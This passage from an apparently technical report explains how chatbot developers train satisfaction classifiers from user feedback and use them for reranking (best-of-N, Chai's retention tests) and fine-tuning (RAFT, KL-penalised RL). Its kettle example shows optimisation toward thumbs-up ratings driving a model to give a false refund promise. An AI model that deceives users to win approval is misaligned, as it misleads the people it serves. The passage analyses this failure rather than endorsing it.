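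This kind of classifier has a more basic problem in reranking, because the user's next message doesn't exist yet when the chatbot must choose a reply. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) measured how much accuracy the classifier loses without that message. They used Xu and colleagues' crowdworker conversations, which have labels on about 39,000 chatbot replies, and hid 80% of the labels to imitate users who rarely rate replies. They trained two versions of a 311-million-parameter classifier, only one of which saw the user's next message. The table gives the balanced accuracy of each.

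| Test conversations | Without the next message | With the next message |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 74.5% | 95.8% |
| Crowdworkers, new topics | 71.5% | 96.7% |
| Public users of BlenderBot 3 | 56.6% | 59.7% |

The jump to 95.8% is largely due to how Xu and colleagues collected the data. Workers who disliked a reply had to use their next message to explain what was wrong with it, so that message nearly revealed the label. BlenderBot 3's users did not have to do this, and including their next message raised the classifier's score by only three points. Both versions of the classifier also did badly on those conversations, which neither had seen in training. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026), which used users' own reports as the correct answers, likewise found that users' next messages revealed dissatisfaction only "to some extent".

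A change of setting can cause even more harm when the estimate serves as a reward. In *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, Rojas-Barahona (2021) trained an estimator on 400 calls to a Pittsburgh bus information service, with each turn rated from 1 to 5 for quality. She then used its estimates as the reward for training dialogue systems on simulated users. On the harder version of the bus task, the resulting system succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 81% for a system trained with a standard reward for completing the task. In preliminary tests on restaurant searches, the system trained with the estimator succeeded only 44% of the time, compared with 99% for the standard reward. The estimator read only the text, and what it had learned from bus calls apparently transferred poorly to conversations about restaurants. A similar mismatch can arise when a chat model changes during training.

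### Turning bad replies into good ones

A classifier that needs the next message can still label old conversations, and Shi and colleagues used theirs this way in a system called JUICER. They hid the labels on 80% of replies and used the classifier to fill them in. This identified many more bad replies, which they used a second model, the reply corrector, to try to fix. The corrector had 3 billion parameters and took the conversation, the bad reply and the user's complaint as input. They trained it on corrections written by workers and on cases where the chatbot had followed a bad reply with a good one.

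For each bad reply, the corrector wrote 60 candidates, and the satisfaction classifier reranked them and picked the one with the highest score. If it judged all 60 to be bad, JUICER skipped the case. Because no user had responded to these candidates, the classifier had to judge them from the conversation and the candidate alone. The version trained for this task was right about 75% of the time. The classifier was also a lenient filter, accepting at least one candidate for 16,893 of 16,989 bad replies.

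Many complaints, such as "You are talking nonsense!", contain nothing a corrector can use. Shi and colleagues therefore measured how closely each complaint resembled the chatbot's next reply, reasoning that a close match meant the chatbot had been able to use the complaint. They kept the best-matching 62% of cases. They then fine-tuned the chat model, BlenderBot 2, on the workers' corrections, the replies that the classifier had labelled good, and the new corrections.

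Crowdworkers who talked to the models marked 33.2% of the original BlenderBot 2's replies as good, and 41.9% after JUICER. Adding DIRECTOR, a method that also trains the model to avoid the tokens typical of bad replies, raised this to 45.5%, close to the 47.0% of the best model trained with all the labels. The workers' overall ratings out of five improved less. They were 3.09 for the original, 3.06 after JUICER and 3.34 with DIRECTOR.

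The classifier's labels seem to account for little of the gain. Fine-tuning on the workers' corrections alone had already raised the share of good replies to 39.4%. That model scored 15.6 on an automatic measure of word overlap with human-written replies. Adding the replies the classifier had labelled good raised the score to 15.8, and adding the machine-written corrections raised it to 16.2. On new topics the three scores were 17.9, 17.9 and 18.5. Most of the benefit beyond the workers' own corrections therefore came from the complaints, which the corrector used to work out what to change. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their setup assumes a written explanation after every bad reply, and real users often don't give one.

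### Using the next message only as a label

The user's next message can help train a classifier that judges replies before they are sent, as long as the message is used only as a label and not as input. *A Transformer-Based User Satisfaction Prediction for Proactive Interaction Mechanism in DuerOS* (2022) describes such a system in the voice assistant DuerOS. The developers inferred satisfaction from the user's next turn, then trained a predictor to judge a candidate response in advance. If the predicted satisfaction was low, the assistant could ask for clarification instead.

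Peng and colleagues used the same division of labour for WildReward, with present-day language models. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, sort users' follow-up messages in WildChat into five levels: outright rejection, correction, unclear, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. They also recovered about 12,300 positive examples from the unclear group, assuming that a user probably liked a reply if they were positive about a closely related exchange a turn or two away. In a check of 20 such cases, this assumption held for 90%. They discarded the remaining unclear cases, which left 186,000 examples.

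The reward model, based on Qwen3 with 4 or 8 billion parameters, sees the conversation and the reply but never the follow-up. Its loss extends binary cross-entropy to four ordered levels. Write $c$ for the level, from 1 for rejection to 4 for explicit satisfaction. The model answers three yes-or-no questions, whether $c$ is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the loss adds up the cross-entropy on each:

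$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}(c>k)\log P(c>k \mid x,y) + \mathbb{1}(c\le k)\log\big(1-P(c>k \mid x,y)\big)\Big].$$

The final score is $1 + \sum_k P(c>k \mid x,y)$, which is the expected level. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. With only two levels, there would be a single question and the ordinary binary loss.

A binary classifier seems able to serve as a reward model, although Peng and colleagues argue that it can't because it doesn't capture how replies rank. In the experiment with Anthropic's data, a binary classifier ranked pairs nearly as well as a model trained on them. Han and colleagues used a different binary classifier, the one trained on hearts, as one of several rewards. Using four levels instead of two does preserve the difference between correcting one detail and rejecting the whole answer.

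WildReward's benchmark results are useful here because most of the tests involve choosing between replies to the same prompt, where recognising the conversation doesn't help. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter version with the best of eight reward models trained mainly on comparisons. On RewardBench, PPE correctness and JudgeBench, the best of the eight is INF-ORM, which has 70 billion parameters.

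| Benchmark | WildReward-8B | Best of the others |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 95.1% |
| RM-Bench, hard version | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 70.2% |

A classifier trained on labels from unrelated conversations can tell better replies to the same prompt from worse ones. It did best where style could mislead or where one answer was factually right. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because users complain about long answers that are wrong.

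Another possible explanation is that the labelling instructions allowed gpt-oss-120b to assess the reply itself when a follow-up was unclear, marking a good reply as positive and a poor one as a rejection. Some labels may therefore record a language model's opinion rather than a user's. The share of positive labels gives some reason to suspect this. In the first sample of follow-ups, complaints outnumbered praise by 17 to 1, but the figures for the final dataset imply that about 55,000 of the 186,000 examples are positive. A broader definition of positive feedback could explain part of the difference, but the published numbers don't show how much.

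Peng and colleagues also tested whether scores are comparable across conversations, using 948 held-out examples with positive or negative feedback. WildReward had a clearly higher AUROC than the models trained on comparisons. This helps anyone who wants to use a single threshold, though the test favoured WildReward somewhat because the test labels came from much the same procedure as its training data. Two of the researchers had also removed complaints that they thought reflected only personal preference. On pairs of replies, WildReward's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 2.8 percentage points after a standard adjustment, compared with 8.8 for a reward model called ArmoRM. When the researchers kept only the pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.2, about half the total, WildReward's accuracy was 87%.

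Finally, they used the scores to train Llama 3.1 8B. For each prompt, the model wrote eight replies, and training raised the probability of the highest-scoring reply relative to the lowest-scoring one. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1% to 62.6%, compared with 60.4% when ArmoRM scored the replies instead. The largest gains were on two benchmarks judged by GPT-4o-mini, so it is unclear whether users would have rated the new replies higher.

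## Reranking candidate replies

A developer can use a satisfaction classifier without changing the chat model at all. For each message from the user, the system draws $N$ replies $y_1, \dots, y_N$ from the chat model, computes a score for each, and sends the one with the highest score:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_i} \, r(x, y_i).$$

The user never sees the others. Researchers call this reranking, best-of-N sampling or, more loosely, rejection sampling.

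Reranking is older than today's chat models, and it helps only if the system can tell which reply is better. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) describes an Alexa chatbot that chose among candidate replies. It reports a live test of six ways of choosing, with over a thousand user ratings. Two learned methods got the best user scores, but the others seemed to choose no better than a simple heuristic.

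### What a second candidate is worth

Suppose the system draws two replies, and each is good with probability $p$, independently of the other. With probability $p^2$ both are good, so the choice doesn't matter. With probability $2p(1-p)$ exactly one is good, and the classifier picks it with probability $a$. Therefore

$$P(\text{good reply sent}) = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,a.$$

BlenderBot 2's replies are good 33.2% of the time. When a classifier chooses between two candidates, the chance of sending a good reply is 33% if it picks at random ($a = 0.5$), 44% if $a = 0.75$, and 55% if it is always right. Both candidates are bad in the remaining 45% of cases, so even a perfect classifier can't select a good reply.

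The accuracy $a$ measures how well the classifier chooses between two replies to the same prompt, so a balanced accuracy of 75% over many conversations doesn't guarantee that 44% of replies will be good. When Xu and colleagues tried reranking with BlenderBot 2, the share rose only to 36.1%.

The independence assumption also flatters the method. Two random draws for one prompt don't influence each other, but the chance of a good reply varies between prompts. If the chat model misreads the kettle shop's policy, a second draw will often repeat the mistake in different words. Write $p_x$ for the chance of a good reply to prompt $x$, with average $p$. Averaging the formula over prompts gives

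$$P(\text{good reply sent}) = p + (2a-1)\big[\,p(1-p) - \operatorname{Var}(p_x)\,\big].$$

The more the prompts differ in difficulty, the less reranking improves the replies. In the extreme case where the model always answers a third of the prompts well and always fails on the rest, reranking gains nothing, however good the classifier is.

The table compares two models that both succeed 33.2% of the time on average. One has the same chance of success on every prompt, while the other succeeds 66.4% of the time on half the prompts and never on the other half.

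| Candidates and classifier | Same chance on every prompt | Half the prompts hopeless |
|---|---|---|
| $N=2$, $a=0.75$ | 44% | 39% |
| $N=2$, perfect | 55% | 44% |
| $N=4$, perfect | 80% | 49% |
| $N=16$, perfect | 99.8% | 50% |

With an imperfect classifier, a larger $N$ also creates more chances for a bad reply to get a high score by mistake.

### How far reranking moves the replies

Reranking changes the distribution of replies that users receive without changing the model's weights. All possible replies can be laid out on a line from 0 to 1, from lowest score to highest, with each taking up a length equal to its probability under the chat model. Drawing one reply is then like picking a random point on the line. Drawing $N$ replies and keeping the best is like picking $N$ random points and keeping the one furthest to the right.

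All $N$ points fall below $v$ with probability $v^N$. So if a reply's stretch runs from $c$ to $d$, and no two replies have the same score, its probability after reranking is

$$\pi^{(N)}(y \mid x) = d^N - c^N.$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give an example with three replies, which have probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. Choosing the best of $N = 4$ samples changes these to 0.008, 0.648 and 0.344. The worst reply is almost never chosen, and the best becomes more than three times as likely.

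Reranking can make a reply at most $N$ times as likely, since $d^N - c^N$ is never more than $N(d-c)$. With four candidates, a reply that the chat model writes once in a million times will appear at most four times in a million.

The KL divergence has a limit too. The rightmost point has density $Nv^{N-1}$, while a single random point has density 1, so the divergence between them is

$$\int_0^1 N v^{N-1} \log\!\big(N v^{N-1}\big)\, dv = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

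This compares points, whereas users receive replies. Every point in one stretch stands for the same reply, and merging outcomes can never increase a KL divergence. Hence

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^{(N)} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the chat model without reranking.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which researchers had quoted for years as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. In the three-reply example, the true divergence at $N = 4$ is 0.45 nats and the bound is 0.64.

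The bound is close when every individual reply is improbable. If no reply has a probability above $\delta$, the gap is at most $2N(N-1)\delta$, which is 0.024 nats for four candidates and $\delta = 0.001$. Long replies usually meet this condition because the model rarely writes the same one twice, but short factual answers often don't. For "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the bound loose even with about 20 candidates.

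They also propose an estimate based on $\varepsilon$, the probability that the chat model gave to the reply the system sent:

$$\hat{D} = (1-\varepsilon)^N\Big[\log N + (N-1)\log(1-\varepsilon) - \tfrac{N-1}{N}\Big] + \big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^N\big]\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^N}{\varepsilon}.$$

A developer would average this over many replies. In the three-reply example, the average is 0.49 nats, which is much closer to the true value than the bound is. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the average never falls below the true divergence. They have not proved this, but tens of thousands of numerical trials produced no counterexample.

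They prove a similar limit on how often a reranked reply beats a single ordinary draw, where the higher-scoring reply wins and a tie counts as half a win. Each of the $N+1$ replies, the $N$ candidates plus the ordinary draw, is equally likely to be the best, so the reranked reply wins at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time.

| $N$ | Largest possible divergence (nats) | Largest possible win rate on the score |
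|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 89% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |

Going from one candidate to four raises the win rate by up to 30 percentage points, and going from four to sixteen adds about 14 more but requires generating four times as many candidates. A win here means a higher classifier score, and users may not prefer the higher-scoring reply.

An alternative is to keep drawing until a reply's score reaches some threshold. If a quarter of replies pass, this takes four draws on average, beats a single ordinary draw 87.5% of the time and moves the distribution by $\log 4$, or 1.39 nats. Best-of-7 can reach the same win rate while moving the distribution by at most 1.09 nats, but it always needs seven draws. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-n reranking gets more reward for a given divergence, while the threshold method gets more for a given amount of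 computation.

The threshold method is awkward for a live chatbot because the number of draws is unpredictable. In the same example, about one message in 18 would need more than ten draws, and if no reply to a prompt passes, the system would keep drawing forever.

### Chai's live experiments

The most detailed public tests of reranking with user labels come from Chai Research, the company behind the Chai app. Irvine and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, as the chat model. They fine-tuned it on novels and other literature because ordinary conversation data made its replies bland. Their classifiers were mostly versions of GPT-2, a much smaller model. The training data for the classifiers came from 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot reply.

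They tried several labels. For continuation, they chose a number $K$ and labelled the last $K$ replies of each conversation 0 and all earlier replies 1. Raising $K$ from 1 to 2 helped, but raising it further did not. They also used labels from requests for a new reply and from star ratings, as well as a joint label that was 1 only if the user kept talking and did not ask for a new reply.

To test a classifier, the researchers randomly assigned users to separate groups that used the chatbot with or without reranking. They followed the groups for twelve hours, or longer if a group had produced fewer than 20,000 sessions, and compared the mean length of conversations. If a classifier beat the previous best on this measure, they measured retention in a thirty-day test on new users, with at least 10,000 in each group. They reported only relative changes because the app and its users changed between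 tests.

Mean conversation length was difficult to measure because a few enormous conversations could greatly change the average. Half of the conversations on Chai had ten messages or fewer, but 0.1% had more than 5,000. Irvine and colleagues therefore averaged only conversations of up to 100 messages. This makes the figure more stable, but if a reply extends a conversation from 90 messages to 150, that conversation is no longer counted.

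The table gives the main results for the design of the reranker. Most tests used four candidates.

| Change | Effect on mean conversation length |
|---|---|
| 8 candidates instead of 4 | +6.9% |
| 16 candidates instead of 4 | +13.6% |
| Ten times as much training data | +11.4 percentage points |
| Ten times as many parameters in the classifier | +5.0 percentage points |

Each doubling of $N$ added about the same amount, and Chai Research likewise reports in a blog post that the gain is proportional to the logarithm of $N$. The company could not test 32 or more candidates because the app became too slow. Two extra seconds of delay reduced length by 6%, which would cancel most of the benefit of going from four candidates to eight. Irvine and colleagues kept $N = 4$ as a compromise between quality, cost and speed.

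More data helped over the whole range the researchers tried, from 62,000 labelled replies to 24 million. With 24 million, conversations were about 50% longer than without reranking. About 14 points of that gain came from a change they made partway through to the classifier's input, from the last three exchanges to the last 256 tokens. Without that change, the gain with 24 million replies would have been about 34%, based on their fitted line.

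Classifier size mattered less. On 12 million examples with the joint label, a classifier with 124 million parameters lengthened conversations by 28.0%, and one with 774 million by 33.0%. Doubling the size to 1.5 billion brought no further gain. A small classifier can therefore achieve most of the gain, which is convenient because it has to score every candidate reply.

The reranker also worked with a different chat model, Pygmalion, which is another fine-tuned version of GPT-J. Compared with the original chat model without reranking, conversations were 16.4% longer with Pygmalion alone, 36.9% longer with the original model plus reranking, and 54.3% longer with Pygmalion plus reranking. Reranking therefore lengthened Pygmalion's conversations by about a third, a slightly smaller proportional gain than for the original model.

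Star ratings gave smaller gains. Rerankers trained to predict ratings of at least two stars and at least three stars lengthened conversations by 8.7% and 9.8% respectively, each give or take about 2.5 points. The one trained to predict the maximum of four stars lengthened them by 1.2%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding four-star ones. This fits the earlier finding by Hancock and colleagues that a classifier detects bad replies more easily than excellent ones.

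The amount of data may explain some of the gap between star ratings and the other labels. According to Chai Research's post, users rated about 1% of replies but asked for a new version of about 20%. On a day with 70 million replies, that is about 700,000 ratings and 14 million requests.

### Longer conversations or returning users

In one test, Irvine and colleagues compared three labels over thirty days. They trained a separate 124-million-parameter classifier on each label and used each one to rerank replies for a different group of new users. The figures are changes relative to a fourth group without reranking.

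| What the classifier predicts | Conversation length | Requests for a new reply | Retention at 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The classifier that predicted whether users would continue the conversation produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. The one that predicted whether users would not request a new reply lengthened conversations by only 3.6% but increased retention twice as much. The researchers' usual procedure would have missed this, because a classifier reached the thirty-day test only if it beat the previous best on conversation length, and a 3.6% gain would have fallen far short.

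Requests for new replies fell by about 8% whichever label the classifier had learned, as the middle column shows. This counts against the obvious explanation, that the no-request classifier screened out more bad replies. Perhaps the two classifiers screened out different bad replies, since one trained on continuation may rank muddled replies highly because users have to query them. We can't tell from the published results, which include no analysis of how the replies differed.

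Each retention figure has an uncertainty of about 4.5 points. Both retry-based labels clearly beat no reranker and probably beat continuation too. The joint label's lead of 5.6 points over the no-request label is too small to establish that adding continuation helped.

The increase in conversation length also varied a good deal between tests of similar classifiers. In a shorter test with 12 million examples, the no-request label lengthened conversations by 20.6%, compared with 3.6% in the longer test, and the continuation label by 50.9%, compared with 23.6%. The shorter test used a larger classifier and a different mix of users, so its percentages are a poor guide to the effect a developer should expect over a month.

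For all three labels, the advantage in retention grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of days, $t$. This pattern fits a power law better than the exponential decay that Irvine and colleagues infer from it, though reranking does seem to slow the loss of users, as they conclude. If retention falls as $t^{-k}$, a slightly smaller $k$ gives an advantage that grows roughly with $\log t$. Under exponential decay, the advantage would grow at least in proportion to $t$.

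Random assignment strengthens these results, and few chatbot studies follow users for a month. But the company measured its own product, and the paper doesn't report absolute retention rates. A 30% relative increase could mean that 13 users in 100 stayed instead of 10, or 1.3 instead of 1. The researchers released their conversations and labels, so outsiders can train similar classifiers, though they can't repeat the live test.

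The preprint also seems unfinished. The gain from $K = 2$ and the margin of error for 16 candidates both appear as "X", and the text contains a reminder to add a hypothesis about why GPT-2 beat another kind of classifier. The abstract reports conversations up to 70% longer, a larger gain than any in the paper's text or tables.

Retention is only a proxy for what users get from the chatbot. Chai's later paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), acknowledges that retention may not match the measures "of true interest". It also measures the average time spent per visiting user, but this too reflects use rather than satisfaction.

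### Evidence from another product

A test at Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, is useful because another company ran it and checked whether higher scores led to more use. In *Let AI Entertain You*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023) reranked two candidate subject lines for notification emails, one taken from the first few words of a user's post and the other written by ChatGPT.

To label the data, the researchers sent one subject line for each post to one group of users and a second to another group. The line with the higher click rate won if the difference was more than 10%. They dropped closer results and posts with fewer than 300 emails, which left about 50,000 examples. Because both subject lines in each comparison were for the same post, the classifier could not do well just by recognising popular topics.

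The classifier picked the winner 66.9% of the time. That is modest, since always choosing the post's own words would have been right about 60% of the time. In live use, however, the classifier helped. Compared with always using the post's own words, using ChatGPT's best subject lines reduced site visits by 2.8%, while letting the classifier choose between the two raised visits by 1%. Much of the benefit probably came from having a safe alternative when ChatGPT's line looked weak.

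The average score was 18% higher with two ChatGPT candidates than with one, and 42% higher with five. In the live test, however, larger sets showed no promising improvement over two. Zeng and colleagues suspect noise, because this experiment, unlike the others, did not share stored subject lines between groups. Even so, the result is a reason not to choose $N$ from the scores alone.

### The price of leaving the model unchanged

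Reranking multiplies the computation needed to write a reply by $N$. Nextdoor could spread this computation over an average of 600 people per post, because the system needed to process each post only once. A chatbot has to generate new candidates for nearly every message. Generating them in parallel reduces the delay but not the total computation. Another option is to rerank short blocks of text as the model writes. Beirami and colleagues report that this generally achieves a similar balance of reward and divergence with a tenth as many candidates.

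Reranking is easy to adopt and undo. Nextdoor used it with ChatGPT, whose weights it could not change. If a classifier turns out to favour bad replies, the developer can switch it off to restore the old behaviour immediately.

For the same reason, the chat model doesn't learn from reranking. It will keep writing the same bad candidates, and as Xu and colleagues note, reranking can't help when none of them is good. A developer who wants the improvement has to keep generating $N$ replies to every message.

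Public evidence of live reranking has been thin since 2023. Chai Research's timeline dates its four-candidate reranker to March of that year. A promotional article about the company, online at WFMJ by June 2025, still lists best-of-N sampling among its methods, along with several that change the model's weights, but doesn't make clear whether the app still reranked live replies. At Meta, Nie and colleagues used their continuation and thumbs-up classifiers, the two they kept out of five, to select replies for a training set, so extra candidates were needed once per training round instead of for every message.

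## Fine-tuning the chat model on the classifier's scores

After fine-tuning, the chat model can write a higher-scoring reply on its first attempt. A developer can train the model to imitate its own top-ranked replies, or use reinforcement learning to raise the average score while penalizing the model for moving away from the reference model.

### Imitating the top-ranked replies

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, describe a simple version of the imitation method. Each round has three steps:

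1. The current chat model writes $K$ replies to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring reply to each prompt.
3. The developer fine-tunes the chat model on the kept replies with the ordinary supervised loss.

The next round starts from the fine-tuned model, and the rounds continue until the reward stops rising. The model generates its own training targets, so a thumbs-down doesn't need to supply one. Lambert calls the method "one of the most widely used yet least documented" and lists Llama 2's chat models among the systems that used it.

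Only the order of the scores matters, so a classifier trained on data with extra hearts needs no correction. The method also needs little memory, because the developer can generate, score and train in separate stages with one model loaded at a time. Dong and colleagues note that PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, typically needs four models loaded at once.

The effect of selection compounds with each round. If the model imitated its targets perfectly, one round would turn it into the best-of-$K$ distribution. The second round would then pick the best of $K$ replies that were each already the best of $K$, which is the same as picking the best of $K^2$ replies from the original model. After $t$ rounds, the model would match the best-of-$K^t$ distribution. The table shows this for the earlier example of three replies with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, using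 four candidates per round.

| Rounds | Same as best of | Worst reply | Middle reply | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.008 | 0.648 | 0.344 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.000 | 0.185 | 0.815 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

A real round moves the model less than this, because limited training doesn't reproduce the target distribution exactly. But it moves the model in the same direction, and with enough rounds nearly all the probability ends up on the reply the classifier scores highest. Dong and colleagues therefore offer an optional penalty, which lowers a reply's reward before ranking if the reply has become more likely than it was under the original model.

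In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) at Meta built a stricter version called CRRAFT. Before ranking the candidates, it discards any that break a set rule, such as a check on facts. It also discards any reply for which $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is above a limit. With a limit of 3, a reply cannot be used as a target if it is more than about 20 times as likely under the model being trained as under the reference model.

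CRRAFT then weights each winning reply by its estimated chance of beating a baseline reply to the same prompt. In plain RAFT, the best of four poor replies has as much influence on the model as the best of four good ones.

### Reinforcement learning with a charge for drift

In reinforcement learning the chat model also writes several replies, but the losing ones count too. Write $R(x,y)$ for the reward, which may be the score $r$ or some function of it. The developer first subtracts the charge for drift,

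$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

and then, in the simplest algorithm, changes the weights by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(R'_i - \bar{R}'\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\bar{R}'$ is the batch average and $\alpha$ is the step size. Replies with above-average rewards become more likely and the others become less likely. When averaged over the model's own replies, the logarithm in the charge is the KL divergence from the reference model, so these steps climb the objective $\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$.

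*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains why the KL penalty is necessary. Without it, a model that maximised reward would always answer a given prompt with the single highest-reward reply, even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. Everyone who asked for a short poem about autumn would get the same poem. The paper cites studies of translation, summarisation and dialogue in which maximising reward alone made the text less fluent and less varied.

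### Deriving the best model

The objective has an exact solution. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the algebra line by line, and it takes only a few steps. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[R(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Since $R = \beta \log e^{R/\beta}$, the reward can go inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{\pi(y\mid x)}.$$

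The numerator is almost a probability distribution over replies, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing by its sum, $Z(x)$, fixes that and defines

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Replacing the numerator with $Z\pi^*$ gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is $\pi^*$.

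The best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales, so it gives no probability to a reply that the reference model would never write. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) finds the same form in work on control theory from 2005 and 2007, and remarks that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

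### Conditioning on a good label

With a binary label, one choice of reward makes the solution easy to interpret. Let the reward be the logarithm of the score, $R = \log r(x,y)$, and set $\beta = 1$. Then $e^{R/\beta}$ is the score itself, and if the score is accurate,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,P(s=1\mid x,y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,P(s=1\mid x,y')} = P(y\mid x, s=1).$$

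The last step applies Bayes' rule, which shows that the best model is the original model conditioned on getting a good label. If a developer collected a vast number of the original model's replies to one prompt and deleted every reply without a good label, the remaining replies would follow the best model's distribution. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, take this distribution as the goal of such training.

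For other values of $\beta$, the factor is $r^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.5$ the model multiplies each reply's probability by the square of its score, and at $\beta = 0.1$ by the score's tenth power. A smaller $\beta$ therefore exaggerates differences between scores.

In the kettle example, suppose the original model gives the man the correct answer in plain words 60% of the time, the correct answer with a warm farewell 30% of the time, and a false promise of a refund 10% of the time. Suppose also that the classifier scores these replies 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and that these scores exactly match how often users in his position would press thumbs-up.

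| $\beta$ | Correct, plain | Correct, with farewell | False promise | Average score | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.32 | 0 |
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 18% | 35% | 47% | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 2% | 15% | 83% | 0.73 | 1.57 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0.3% | 99.7% | 0.80 | 2.28 |

The average score rises at every step, while the share of true answers falls from 90% to almost nothing. This happens because users rate the false promise higher than the true answer, and a smaller $\beta$ gives that preference more weight. The classifier has made no error, and the training has worked as intended.

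Using the raw score as the reward, instead of its logarithm, produces a different model. At $\beta = 1$ the three shares would be 52%, 32% and 16%. With the raw score, going from 0.4 to 0.8 adds twice as much reward as going from 0.2 to 0.4, whereas with the logarithm both add the same amount. The choice matters more for rare labels. If one reply gets a heart 0.1% of the time and another 0.2%, the logarithmic reward doubles the second reply's relative probability at $\beta = 1$, but the raw reward raises it by only 0.1%. A value of $\beta$ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward.

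A third choice of reward is $z$, the classifier's output before the function $\sigma$ turns it into a score. Wang and colleagues warn that this reward never levels off. Raising a reply's score from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies its relative probability by about 10 at $\beta = 1$, although few users would notice the difference. With $\log r$ as the reward, the factor is 1.01.

A version of the logarithmic reward for models trained on comparisons measures each reply against a reference reply. In tests, chat models trained with it won more often than those trained with the untransformed reward at every distance from the starting model, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted language model. The untransformed reward also encouraged chat models to turn answers into lists and tell people to consult a professional, and the logarithmic version reduced both habits.

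This benefit probably wouldn't apply to hearts, because the logarithm levels off only as the score approaches 1. When scores are close to 0, $\log r$ and $z$ are nearly equal, so a reward for a very rare label would keep growing almost as if the developer had used $z$.

### How the two methods relate

The developer could sample from $\pi^*$ without training anything. With $R = \log r$ and $\beta = 1$, the system would draw a reply, send it with probability equal to its score, and otherwise draw again. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) gives the general rule, which is to accept a reply with probability $e^{(R-R_{\max})/\beta}$, where $R_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the reward. This method samples from $\pi^*$ exactly but can be very slow. If one reply in a thousand gets a heart, and $R_{\max}$ is the reward for a reply that is certain to get one, the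 system needs about a thousand draws per message.

That cost is why practitioners keep the best of a fixed number of draws. The same paper shows that this kind of selection also solves the KL-penalised problem, but for a reshaped reward. For best-of-$N$, the reshaped reward follows from the density $Nv^{N-1}$ in the account of reranking, where $v$ is the share of the chat model's replies that score lower. Up to a constant, that density is $e^{(N-1)\log v}$, so best-of-$N$ is the optimum at $\beta = 1$ for the reward

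$$R = (N-1)\log v.$$

Drawing more candidates therefore works much like lowering $\beta$, except that $v$ depends only on a reply's rank. If four replies score 0.020, 0.021, 0.022 and 0.023, best-of-$N$ favours the last as strongly as if it had scored 0.9.

### Mixing several rewards

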